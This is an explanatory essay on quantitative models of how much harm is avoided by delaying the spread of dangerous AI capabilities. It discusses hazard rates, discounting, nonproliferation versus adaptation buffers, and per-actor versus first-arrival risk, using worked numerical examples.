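# Quantitative models of the value of delaying the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

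## What are these models trying to measure?

Models of the value of delay estimate how much expected harm a society avoids when a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capability reaches additional actors later than it otherwise would. A capability is a specific thing that an AI system can help a person do, such as break into a power grid's control systems or engineer a dangerous virus. At first, one or a few developers have the capability. They can keep the system private, offer supervised access to it, or publish it for anyone to use, and governments can influence their choice. Restricting access lengthens the *lag*, which is the time between a leading developer first having a capability and a given other actor or group getting it.

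In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity work, through Project Glasswing. The recipients could look for flaws in widely used software and fix them before attackers had a similarly capable tool. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares this to quarantine in a pandemic, which gains time but does not cure anyone. The value of that time depends on how long it lasts, how defenders use it, and what benefits everyone else misses in the meantime.

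### How a capability spreads

Other actors have several ways to catch up with the first developer. A competitor can train a similar system itself, which gets easier as the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. It can also use *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the technique also works on other companies' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and adds that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes similar campaigns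 and judges that distillation significantly shortens development and cuts training costs for the companies that practise it.

Capabilities can also spread through theft and leaks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

Finally, a developer may deliberately publish a capable system as an *open-weight model*, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. This benefits users, who can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change. But a company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute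 (AISI), points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines where nobody can monitor them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the word *substitute* for an adequate replacement that an actor obtains despite a restriction. Whether a replacement is adequate depends on the purpose, since a model might be good enough at finding software flaws but unable to carry out a whole intrusion. The paper lists the routes to a substitute as independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by foreign or competing developers. The fastest route determines when the actor gets one. Most restrictions affect only one or two of these routes. Keeping the weights on a company's servers prevents downloads, but customers can still distil the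 model through its public interface. Closing fraudulent accounts makes distillation harder but does nothing about a rival that trains its own system.

The length of a lag depends on the capability and the follower. On AISI's cybersecurity tests in mid-2026, leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for a later model. On general measures, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put one open-weight model 93 days behind the best proprietary systems and another 177 days. A model with a good general score may still lag further in a dangerous field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models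 on cyber tasks.

### Lasting nonproliferation or a limited buffer

People who favour restrictions disagree about whether the aim is to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading or to make good use of the time before they spread. They agree on most of the premises. Both groups think that AI advances in coding and scientific research may make it much easier to disable infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that some people would try. They also think that society cannot currently prevent such attacks reliably, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions.

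Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argued from such premises in 2025 for a lasting policy of nonproliferation. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means preventing more states or groups from obtaining weapons. In their version, governments would track advanced AI chips to limit who gets them, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make the models less helpful to attackers. The purpose is to keep tools that could cause a catastrophe from terrorists and other malicious actors. They deal separately with the race between great powers to build the most advanced systems.

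In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns the most advanced system of the day, whose training takes more money and computing power every year, which keeps the number of organisations to watch small. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year. Preventing misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability target, because an attacker who needs a certain level of help has no reason to care whether a better model exists elsewhere.

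Toner illustrates the difference with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the uranium needed for a small bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants and large stocks of ore. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive even as they became less effective. She writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

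Toner instead treats the lag as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Defenders may use the best available models to build security tools, but much of the preparation need not involve AI. She mentions training critical infrastructure operators, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring.

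Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay its end, the date when the capability becomes widely available. She supports limited measures to do this, and she values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The second is to start the buffer sooner by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier. Developers already run *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. A clear warning from such a trial lets defenders start before the danger is fully present. In 2025 she thought the evidence on whether models help novices create known pathogens was already clear enough to start work on countermeasures. Earlier forecasting doesn't require restricting anyone, so a quantitative model that attributes all preparation time to restrictions will overstate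 their value.

Toner does not expect adaptation to keep up if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval. Adaptation could also fail against a single threat, for example if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators cannot change their practices in time. Her argument also leaves out *loss of control*, the danger that AI systems escape human direction. Societies have long experience of adapting to bad actors with new tools, but none of managing machines more capable than people. The frontier may be the right target for addressing that danger and competition between states. Export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to assemble the hundreds of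 thousands of chips in a leading cluster.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still have a serious case for lasting restriction where defence is slow or impossible. An extra year is of little use if everyone then gains a weapon that nobody has found a way to defend against. A restriction can also be worth keeping even if it doesn't stop every attacker. Commey observes that opportunistic attackers usually have fewer ways to obtain substitutes than well-resourced ones, so a barrier that a state gets round in months could hold back a lone amateur for much longer. This argument weakens as capable models become free to download, because the amateur then needs no special access.

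Evidence that the lag is short supports Toner's view that restrictions erode, but it also makes her remedy harder to carry out. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. They grant that short restrictions can give defenders time, but they worry that a policy based mainly on nonproliferation could fail all at once after a single breakthrough in cheap training, and do the most damage where nobody had invested in defences. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren thinks nonproliferation has reached that point of failure in cybersecurity. He reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a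 sign that they no longer believe anyone can confine AI's offensive abilities to benign users.

The two camps may disagree less than their language suggests. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two so that defenders can adapt first. The case for such a policy depends on what the delay achieves.

### Four entries in the account

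Suppose a restriction keeps a tool for attacking hospital networks away from criminal groups for six more months. The restriction's effects fall into four categories, three of them gains and one a loss.

The simplest quantity is *harm postponed*. If a group that would have attacked in January attacks in July instead, and the same hospitals lose the same systems, society gains only six months without the damage. For harm that recurs, such as a steady run of extortion attacks, a later start also means fewer attacks before any given date.

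*Harm prevented because defences improved* covers what the hospitals can do with the six months. If they repair their software and rehearse their recovery, the July attack may fail or do less damage. Bernardi and colleagues call such preparation proactive adaptation, whereas reactive adaptation begins once harm appears. Delay doesn't guarantee that anyone will prepare well. Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's experience with Covid-19, where strict controls suppressed the virus for about two years. A devastating wave of deaths followed when the controls ended, because the vaccines were less potent and uptake among the elderly was low. They expect a similar outcome from restricting access to AI unless someone turns the models into working tools for hospitals and utilities, which often lack the staff to use a powerful model even when they are given one.

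The third entry is *harm avoided because the danger ended meanwhile*. The hospitals might replace the vulnerable equipment on a schedule they had set years before, or an unrelated invention might make the attack useless. The restriction would not have caused either change, but it would have protected the hospitals by keeping the tool from attackers while it still worked. Models represent this possibility as a *resolution rate*, the yearly chance that the danger ends for reasons other than the restriction. Keeping this entry separate from improved defences matters because a delay can prevent harm here even if defenders make no use of the extra time.

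The *benefits lost by waiting* count against these gains. Bernardi and colleagues note that the knowledge of virology that might help a bioterrorist also helps students and scientists who want to combat disease. Removing it from a model removes it for all of them. Ee and Kraprayoon add that limited access slows the arrival of life-saving innovations, makes developers' claims harder to check, and creates a divide between organisations with and without the technology. Commey warns that a restriction can also delay defenders more than the sophisticated adversaries it is aimed at. A careful analysis counts the resulting damage only once, either as weaker defence or as a lost benefit.

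### Hazard, cumulative hazard and discounting

To turn the entries into numbers, the models need a measure of danger over time. This measure is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a harmful event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 0.02 per month means that if no harmful event has happened by the start of a month, there is roughly a 2% chance of one during that month.

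The *cumulative hazard* is the hazard rate added up over a period. For example, a rate of 0.02 per month for six months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. A cumulative hazard of H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 0.12 means a probability of about 11.3% that the event happens within the six months. The two figures are nearly equal when the cumulative hazard is small, but the gap widens as it grows, because the cumulative hazard has no upper limit while a probability cannot exceed 100%.

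A *discount rate* is the percentage by which a harm or benefit counts for less with each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a harm that would count as 100 today counts as about 97 if it happens a year from now. Delaying an attack from January to July reduces its weight by only about 1.5% if it would do the same damage either way. If a model with that discount rate assigns a large value to the delay, the value must come mainly from a chance that the attack will do less damage in July or never happen.

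## How does a hazard rate turn months of delay into avoided harm?

The simplest model of delay has one dangerous capability and one possible catastrophe. The capability reaches attackers T years from now. The hazard rate is zero until then and a constant h afterwards. This h is the total hazard from everyone who holds the capability, whether or not that total grows with the number of holders. The catastrophe would cause damage D and can happen only once. The yearly discount rate is ρ.

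### From a hazard rate to an expected loss

Suppose s years have passed since the capability reached attackers. The chance that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet is e^(−hs), so the chance that it happens in the next short interval, ds, is h·e^(−hs)·ds. It would then fall T + s years from now, and its damage would count today as D·e^(−ρ(T+s)). Multiplying the damage by the chance, and adding up over all values of s from zero to infinity, gives:

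Expected loss = D·e^(−ρT)·h/(h + ρ)

With h at 2% a year and ρ at 3%, the fraction h/(h + ρ) is 0.4. If D is 100 and attackers get the capability today, the expected loss is 40.

A restriction that holds the capability back for L years replaces T with T + L. This multiplies the expected loss by e^(−ρL), so the delay avoids a share 1 − e^(−ρL) of the loss. With ρ at 3% a year, a six-month delay avoids about 1.5%, and the expected loss falls from 40 to 39.4. This share doesn't depend on the hazard rate h. Raising h to 20% a year increases the expected loss to 87, but six months of delay still avoids only 1.5% of it, or 1.3.

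The saving is small because the delay mostly postpones harm. Without discounting, the delay saves nothing, since a constant hazard that lasts forever makes the catastrophe certain. At a hazard of 2% a year, the catastrophe comes on average 50 years after the capability spreads, and the restriction moves that average date from 50 years from now to 50 and a half. The delay can increase the loss if D grows faster than the discount rate, for example because more of the economy comes to depend on the vulnerable systems.

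The philosopher David Thorstad gets a similar result for human extinction in *High risk, low reward*. If every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, then removing the risk completely for N centuries adds only N centuries' worth of value, because the old risk returns afterwards. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* covers the reverse case, in which progress and humanity's end both come a year earlier. People then lose one year at today's quality of life and get nothing to replace it. In both cases the date of the disaster moves with everything else. A delay prevents harm only if something else in the model stays fixed or improves while the capability is delayed.

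### Three ways for a delay to prevent harm

The table gives the probability of catastrophe, without discounting, when h starts at 2% a year. The formulas are for a delay of L years.

| Assumption | Probability with delay L | No delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger never ends or changes | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The danger ends ten years from now | 1 − e^(−h(10−L)) | 18.1% | 16.5% |
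| The danger ends at a resolution rate r of 20% a year | e^(−rL)·h/(h + r) | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| The danger ends ten years from now, and the delay halves h | 1 − e^(−(h/2)(10−L)) | 18.1% | 8.6% |

**A fixed horizon.** Suppose hospitals will replace all their vulnerable equipment in exactly ten years, whatever attackers do. A one-year delay then leaves nine years of danger and cuts the cumulative hazard from 0.20 to 0.18. The delay helps most at a hazard of about 10.5% a year, where it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 3.9 percentage points. At 50% a year, it lowers that probability only from 99.3% to 98.9%, because a catastrophe is almost certain within nine years anyway.

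A horizon can also be an accounting convention. An analyst who stops counting after ten years gets the same 16.5%, even though the danger continues after that and the delay has only pushed a year of it out of the calculation. Over fifty years, the same one-year delay saves 0.7 percentage points, compared with almost 1.7 over ten. A result that shrinks in this way needs an argument that the danger will end.

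Usually nobody knows when a danger will end, and a **resolution rate** expresses that uncertainty. In the table's formula, e^(−rL) is the chance that the danger still exists when attackers get the capability, and h/(h + r) is the chance that the catastrophe then happens before the danger ends. The mathematics is the same as for discounting, with r in place of ρ, but here delay lowers the probability of the catastrophe itself. At a resolution rate of 20% a year, six months of delay removes 9.5% of the risk, about six times the share that a 3% discount rate gives.

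This version assumes the danger can end during the delay. But manufacturers may fix a flaw only after attacks have cost their customers money. In that case, the danger can't begin to resolve until the capability spreads, so the probability stays at 9.1% however long the delay. A restriction could also lower r if it kept the capability from the researchers who would have found the remedy.

If defenders use the year of delay to halve the hazard on arrival, the probability falls to 8.6%. Most of that reduction comes from the better defences, since halving the hazard without any delay would give 9.5%, while delay without better defences would give 16.5%. The gain doesn't depend on the danger ending. In the discounted model with no horizon, a year's delay that halves h reduces the expected loss from 40 to 24.3. Postponement alone accounts for only 1.2 of that reduction. The halving is an assumption,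 and the actual reduction in hazard depends on what defenders do with the time.

### Single catastrophes and recurring harm

For recurring harm, such as extortion attacks on hospitals, h can stand for the average number of attacks a year and d for the damage each one does. The expected loss is then d·h·e^(−ρT)/ρ. With two attacks a year, damage of 10 each and a discount rate of 3%, the expected loss is 667 if the attacks start now. A six-month delay avoids 1.5% of this, the same share as before, or 9.9, which is almost exactly the damage from half a year of attacks.

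Without discounting, the delay avoids the full half-year of harm, or 10, because later attacks don't replace the ones it prevents. In the model of a single catastrophe that must happen eventually, the same delay saves nothing. The case for delay is therefore much easier to make for common crimes than for a single disaster, even though the disaster may matter far more.

The calculation fails if the delayed attacks still happen later. Suppose a tool exploits a single flaw, each of a thousand companies can be attacked through it only once, and criminals will eventually attack them all. Delaying the start from January to July postpones the attacks without preventing any. An analyst therefore has to check whether new targets keep appearing, as they do when companies keep installing new software with new flaws.

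### Danger from having a technology and from acquiring it

The danger described so far accumulates for as long as attackers hold the capability. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, calls this a *state risk*. The probability of disaster grows with the time spent in the dangerous state. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk*, or *transition risk*, comes from the change to a new state. Its size doesn't generally depend on how long the change takes, so there is no presumption for or against postponing the change. The entry credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

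Releasing a hacking tool can create both a one-time risk and a continuing one. In the first days, attackers may use the tool on flaws that nobody has repaired, with perhaps a 10% chance of a disaster. After that, a smaller danger continues for as long as people use the tool. Releasing it in July instead of January shortens the period of continuing danger before any fixed end date. But the initial risk stays at 10% unless someone repairs the flaws or the danger ends in the meantime.

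A delay also lengthens the period before the capability spreads, when the hazard is above zero because someone may steal the capability from its developer or the developer may misuse it. If the hazard rate is h₀ before the capability spreads and h₁ afterwards, a delay of L years reduces the cumulative hazard before a fixed end date by (h₁ − h₀)·L. With h₀ at 0.5% and h₁ at 2%, a year's delay lowers the ten-year probability of harm to 16.9%, compared with 16.5% if h₀ were zero. If h₀ is larger than h₁, for instance because wide access would let defenders repair systems that people can already attack, the delay increases the risk.

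This matters even more when a policy slows AI development as well as the spread of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It separates state hazard, which builds up every month that a model of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which builds up with every unit of capability that developers add. Slowing development spreads the same capability gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. During a pause, step hazard stops building up, but existing models continue to add state hazard.

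The balance between state hazard and step hazard can determine whether slowing down helps. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) takes a 75% probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that half of the underlying hazard is state hazard. A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If developers took twice as long over every stage and learned nothing about safety, the state half would double, raising the total to 2.08 and the probability to 87.5%. Safety research would have to cut the total hazard by a third to bring the probability back to 75%. If all the hazard were step hazard, the slower pace would leave the probability at 75%, and any safety gain would lower it.

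Nobody has measured these quantities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* varies the state share and also tries a 25% probability of catastrophe, while *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that no one has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) sets the productivity of safety research so that a pause of a chosen length brings the risk to 40%. The AI Futures Project estimated that figure for a different situation, in which developers must make a documented case that their systems are safe, and the paper calls its use here a modelling assumption. The paper also places three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability range, which implies that the danger per unit of capability is nine times as high at the end as at the start. Because such models assume how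 much a pause reduces risk, they can show the consequences of that assumption but are not evidence for it.

### Growth and the time of perils

Any world that already contains dangerous technology has state risk, so halting technological progress does not make it safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines what this means for the overall speed of progress. The paper covers existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

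In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard over the whole future. If the hazard never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances. If the hazard falls fast enough for X to be finite, faster progress lowers X, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. A sudden advance may raise next year's hazard and still improve the odds of long-term survival.

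This leaves open why the hazard would ever fall. In the fuller version, a planner can give up consumption for safety. Technology A is the most that society could consume, and the planner chooses a fraction x of it, so that consumption is A·x. The hazard rate δ is:

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. Since α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. Since β is larger than α, society could reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety. The condition β > 1 means safety measures have diminishing returns.

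At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner sacrifices a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough (γ > 1 in their notation). Otherwise the hazard falls too slowly, or levels off above zero, and catastrophe is certain.

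In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, spending ten extra years at today's hazard would add 0.01 to the cumulative hazard X and lower the chance of survival by roughly 0.65 points. The effect is small because ten years at 0.1% make up little of the total risk.

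The result changes when the danger comes from the transition. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Suppose progress doubles in speed and policy stays the same:

- If ζ is 1, the hazard doubles but lasts half as long, so the total risk is unchanged.
- If ζ is 2, the hazard quadruples for half the time and the total doubles. Slower progress is then safer.
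- If ζ is 0.5, the total falls by about 29%.

An optimal planner responds to faster progress with more safety measures, so faster progress can reduce the risk even at some values of ζ above 1. This result assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

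Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument gives little reason to oppose a restriction on one dangerous capability, because it concerns a balanced acceleration of all technology. They acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may work better than changing the overall speed. They also construct a case in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. In that case, speeding up technology can turn a finite total risk into an infinite one and make survival impossible. This resembles the resolution-rate model, where delay helps because protection keeps arriving while the dangerous capability is held back. The abstract of their 2025 version claims only that the overall growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

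Thorstad doubts the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. He shows that reducing today's risk has enormous value only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century during the period. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century. If the period lasts twenty centuries instead, the value falls to 0.4 centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, the value is 1.6 centuries.

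He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but has two objections. The first is that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's sole-authored 2020 model, whereas most people who worry about engineered pandemics or AI blame technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could direct them towards it. His second objection is that societies may not act like an optimal planner. Safety benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave it to others to provide, and politicians with short terms neglect the distant future.

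Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The model does make technology the source of danger, but it still relies on good policy. They accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, and they cite work arguing that actual spending on existential safety is far from optimal. Thorstad's objection remains strongest against this reliance on good policy. For a delay in the spread of one capability, the time of perils can be much smaller and easier to check. Flawed hospital software may have a known replacement date, even if nobody knows whether humanity as a whole will ever become safe.

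### What should the discount rate stand for?

Analysts use a discount rate for at least three different things. *Pure time preference* means caring less about a harm simply because it comes later. *Background risk* is the chance that some unrelated event will make the harm irrelevant, for example by destroying what the attack would have damaged. A third use is the chance that the problem will be overtaken, which this model already represents with the resolution rate. All three enter the formula in the same way, so a model can add them together:

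Expected loss = D·e^(−(ρ+r)T)·h/(h + ρ + r)

With ρ at 3%, r at 20% and h at 2%, a one-year delay reduces the expected loss by about 21%. Almost all of this reduction comes from r. An analyst who reported only a discount rate of 23% would hide that the result depends on a forecast of how soon the danger will end.

Thorstad notes that many philosophers see no good reason for pure time preference, because it is hard to see why the date of a benefit should change how much it matters. Discounting for uncertainty is easier to defend. A high risk of extinction makes distant benefits less likely to arrive, so it can justify much of the same discounting without time preference. Natural extinction risk adds almost nothing to the discount rate over a few years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts it below one in 870,000 a year.

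If the rate includes a factor, the rest of the model must not count it again. Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares dates for launching an AI far more capable than people, which might kill everyone or greatly extend their lives. He models deaths from ordinary causes separately, so his discount rate covers only pure time preference. If the launch carries a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the optimal delay in his model is zero without discounting and 29 years at a discount rate of 3%. Discounting shrinks the value of the centuries of extra life that success would bring, but barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the optimal delay at 3% falls back to zero.

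The three meanings also differ in whether they apply to benefits as well as harms. Time preference reduces the weight of both later harms and later benefits, as does the chance of a background catastrophe that would end both. The chance that a defence overtakes a particular attack reduces only the harm from that attack. A model that used the 23% rate for everything would also discount the medical discoveries and other benefits that people lose by waiting, even though a patch for hospital software doesn't make those benefits less valuable.

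## Does the danger begin with the first capable actor or grow with each one?

In the simplest model, h is the combined hazard rate from everyone who holds the capability, and it stays constant once attackers have it. This leaves open whether almost all the hazard comes from the first dangerous actor to get the capability or whether each additional holder adds to it. Depending on which is true, the same six-month delay can be worthless or can halve the risk.

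### One example, two structures

Under *first-arrival risk*, catastrophe follows with probability q when the first dangerous actor gets the capability. Otherwise it never happens, however many others get the capability later. The first dangerous actor is the first holder willing to cause the harm, or careless enough to, and may not be the developer that built the system. Suppose every copy of some widely used software has the same flaw. The first serious attack either succeeds everywhere at once or alerts the manufacturer, which repairs the flaw for everyone. As with a step risk, delay lowers the probability of disaster only if q falls in the meantime.

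Under *per-actor risk*, N(t) actors hold the capability at time t, and each independently carries a small yearly hazard p. The total hazard rate is p·N(t), so the probability of a catastrophe by time T is:

P = 1 − exp(−p∫N dt), with the integral running from 0 to T

The integral counts actor-years. Ten actors who hold the capability for three years create the same risk as thirty who hold it for one.

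In this example, each actor's hazard p is 0.0001 a year. Ten actors have the capability at first, and their number doubles every six months as costs fall and copies spread. After four years, 2,560 actors have it. They have accumulated 1,839 actor-years, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.184 and a 16.8% probability of catastrophe. If a restriction makes the whole process start six months later and the end date stays the same, the number of actors reaches only 1,280. The total falls to 916 actor-years, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 8.8%.

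If the danger is instead a first-arrival risk with q fixed at 16.8%, the same six-month delay doesn't reduce the risk, because the first dangerous actor still arrives long before the end date. If better defences were lowering q at a rate of 20% a year, the delay would reduce q to 15.2%.

An expert who put the four-year risk at 16.8% could believe either that the danger begins with the first capable actor or that it grows with each one. Even an accurate estimate of the total risk is therefore not enough to determine the value of a delay.

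### Why the risk halves, and when it doesn't

A six-month delay removes the last six months of the original growth curve, when the most actors hold the capability. When the number of holders doubles every six months, those months contain half of all the actor-years. If it doubled once a year, the same delay would remove only about 30% of the hazard.

As with a constant hazard, the reduction in risk depends on the fixed end date. If the danger instead ends four years after attackers get the capability, the risk returns to 16.8%.

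Keeping a model private for six months can shift the whole growth curve if nobody finds another route to the capability. Closing fraudulent accounts may slow growth by making each new holder take longer to appear. Selling required equipment only to licensed laboratories may cap the number of holders. The table applies each change to the example. In the ten-year column, the number of holders levels off at 2,560 unless a restriction caps it sooner.

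| Restriction | Holders after four years | Risk within four years | Risk within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 16.8% | 82.1% |
| Start shifted by six months | 1,280 | 8.8% | 79.6% |
| Doubling every eight months | 640 | 5.9% | 76.3% |
| Cap at 160 holders | 160 | 4.2% | 13.0% |

All three restrictions cut the risk by about half or more over four years, but only the cap still makes a large difference over ten. Once the number of holders has levelled off, a six-month delay removes only half a year at the maximum number of holders, or 1,280 actor-years out of about 17,200. Slower growth also only postpones the plateau, here by 16 months. The cap keeps its value for as long as it holds, but Toner's point about fixed-capability targets fully applies to it, since a cap has to exclude more people every year as the capability gets cheaper.

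Under first-arrival risk, every percentage in the table would be 16.8%. A cap of 160 would help only if it excluded every dangerous actor, and delaying the hundredth holder would achieve nothing. The useful restrictions would be those that protect the first systems from theft or delay the first dangerous actor while defenders reduce q.

### Vulnerable worlds

The best-known argument that danger grows with access is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity. If everyone could do it, hundreds of people probably would. Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. His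 hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless societies become far better at policing individuals and at governing the world together.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. At one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, but the expected number among 2,560 randomly chosen holders would be 0.003. His argument therefore applies to technologies that almost anyone can use, and gives much less reason to worry about the step from ten laboratories to a hundred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI, warning that if many people had access to sufficiently powerful tools, a single person might be enough to cause devastation.

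Besides easy access, Bostrom describes a vulnerability in which the first use of a technology causes a disaster that nobody intended. Scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had correctly concluded that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, the number of countries that later acquired the bomb would not have mattered. Bostrom imagines a case where the physicists thought there was a 1% chance of ignition and ten more years of study could have settled the question. That delay would have been valuable because it could have changed the decision to test.

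He also gives a reason to distrust the halving in the worked example. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be, so it might take one attacker or ten thousand to devastate civilisation. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the number of attackers matters only when the number required falls between the old total and the new one. That interval covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 6% of a range of five orders and 10% of a range of three. The same reasoning applies to halving the number of actor-years when p is very uncertain, because for most values of p the danger is either close to certain or close to zero both before and after the halving.

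Bostrom thinks restrictions are more promising in a technology's first years, when using it may still require specialised equipment and training. Screening everyone who works in a few laboratories is feasible and could reduce the risk for long enough to put other protections in place.

### Counting the people who could do it

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) estimates how long technological civilisations last using two numbers. E is the number of entities with the means to end civilisation, and P is the probability per year that each one uses it, on purpose or by mistake. The first use ends civilisation, so the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E·P) years.

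For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival time of 1,000 years then requires P to be no higher than 0.00035. For biotechnology, he searched a medical database and found that about 180,000 people had each published at least five papers involving genetic techniques over eight years. If some new technique gave 10,000 people the means to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it, the cumulative risk would reach 1% in about ten years.

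Growth in E greatly shortens these times. Sotos calculates that a median of 600 years becomes about 190 if the number of holders grows by 1% a year. His formula for growing exposure is the same integral as in the worked example. With p = 0.0001 and a constant ten actors, the median survival time would be 693 years. If the number of actors doubles every six months without limit, the median is just under five years. A six-month delay adds exactly six months to that median, even though it halves the risk before a fixed date. Whether the delay prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it again depends on whether the danger ends.

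Sotos doubts that this period of exposure would end soon. A defence may work against only one kind of attack, and living things may be vulnerable to a very large number of them. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilisation could remain exposed for a million years. He adds that a remedy would help only if someone also detected the attack, produced billions of doses and decided in time to use them.

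The formula correctly shows how fast a tiny individual probability adds up, but both inputs are guesses. Publishing papers on genetic techniques doesn't show that someone could build and deliver a weapon, and Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms. He chose the values of P to illustrate the formula and did not estimate them from data. The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds completely.

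### Harm without malice

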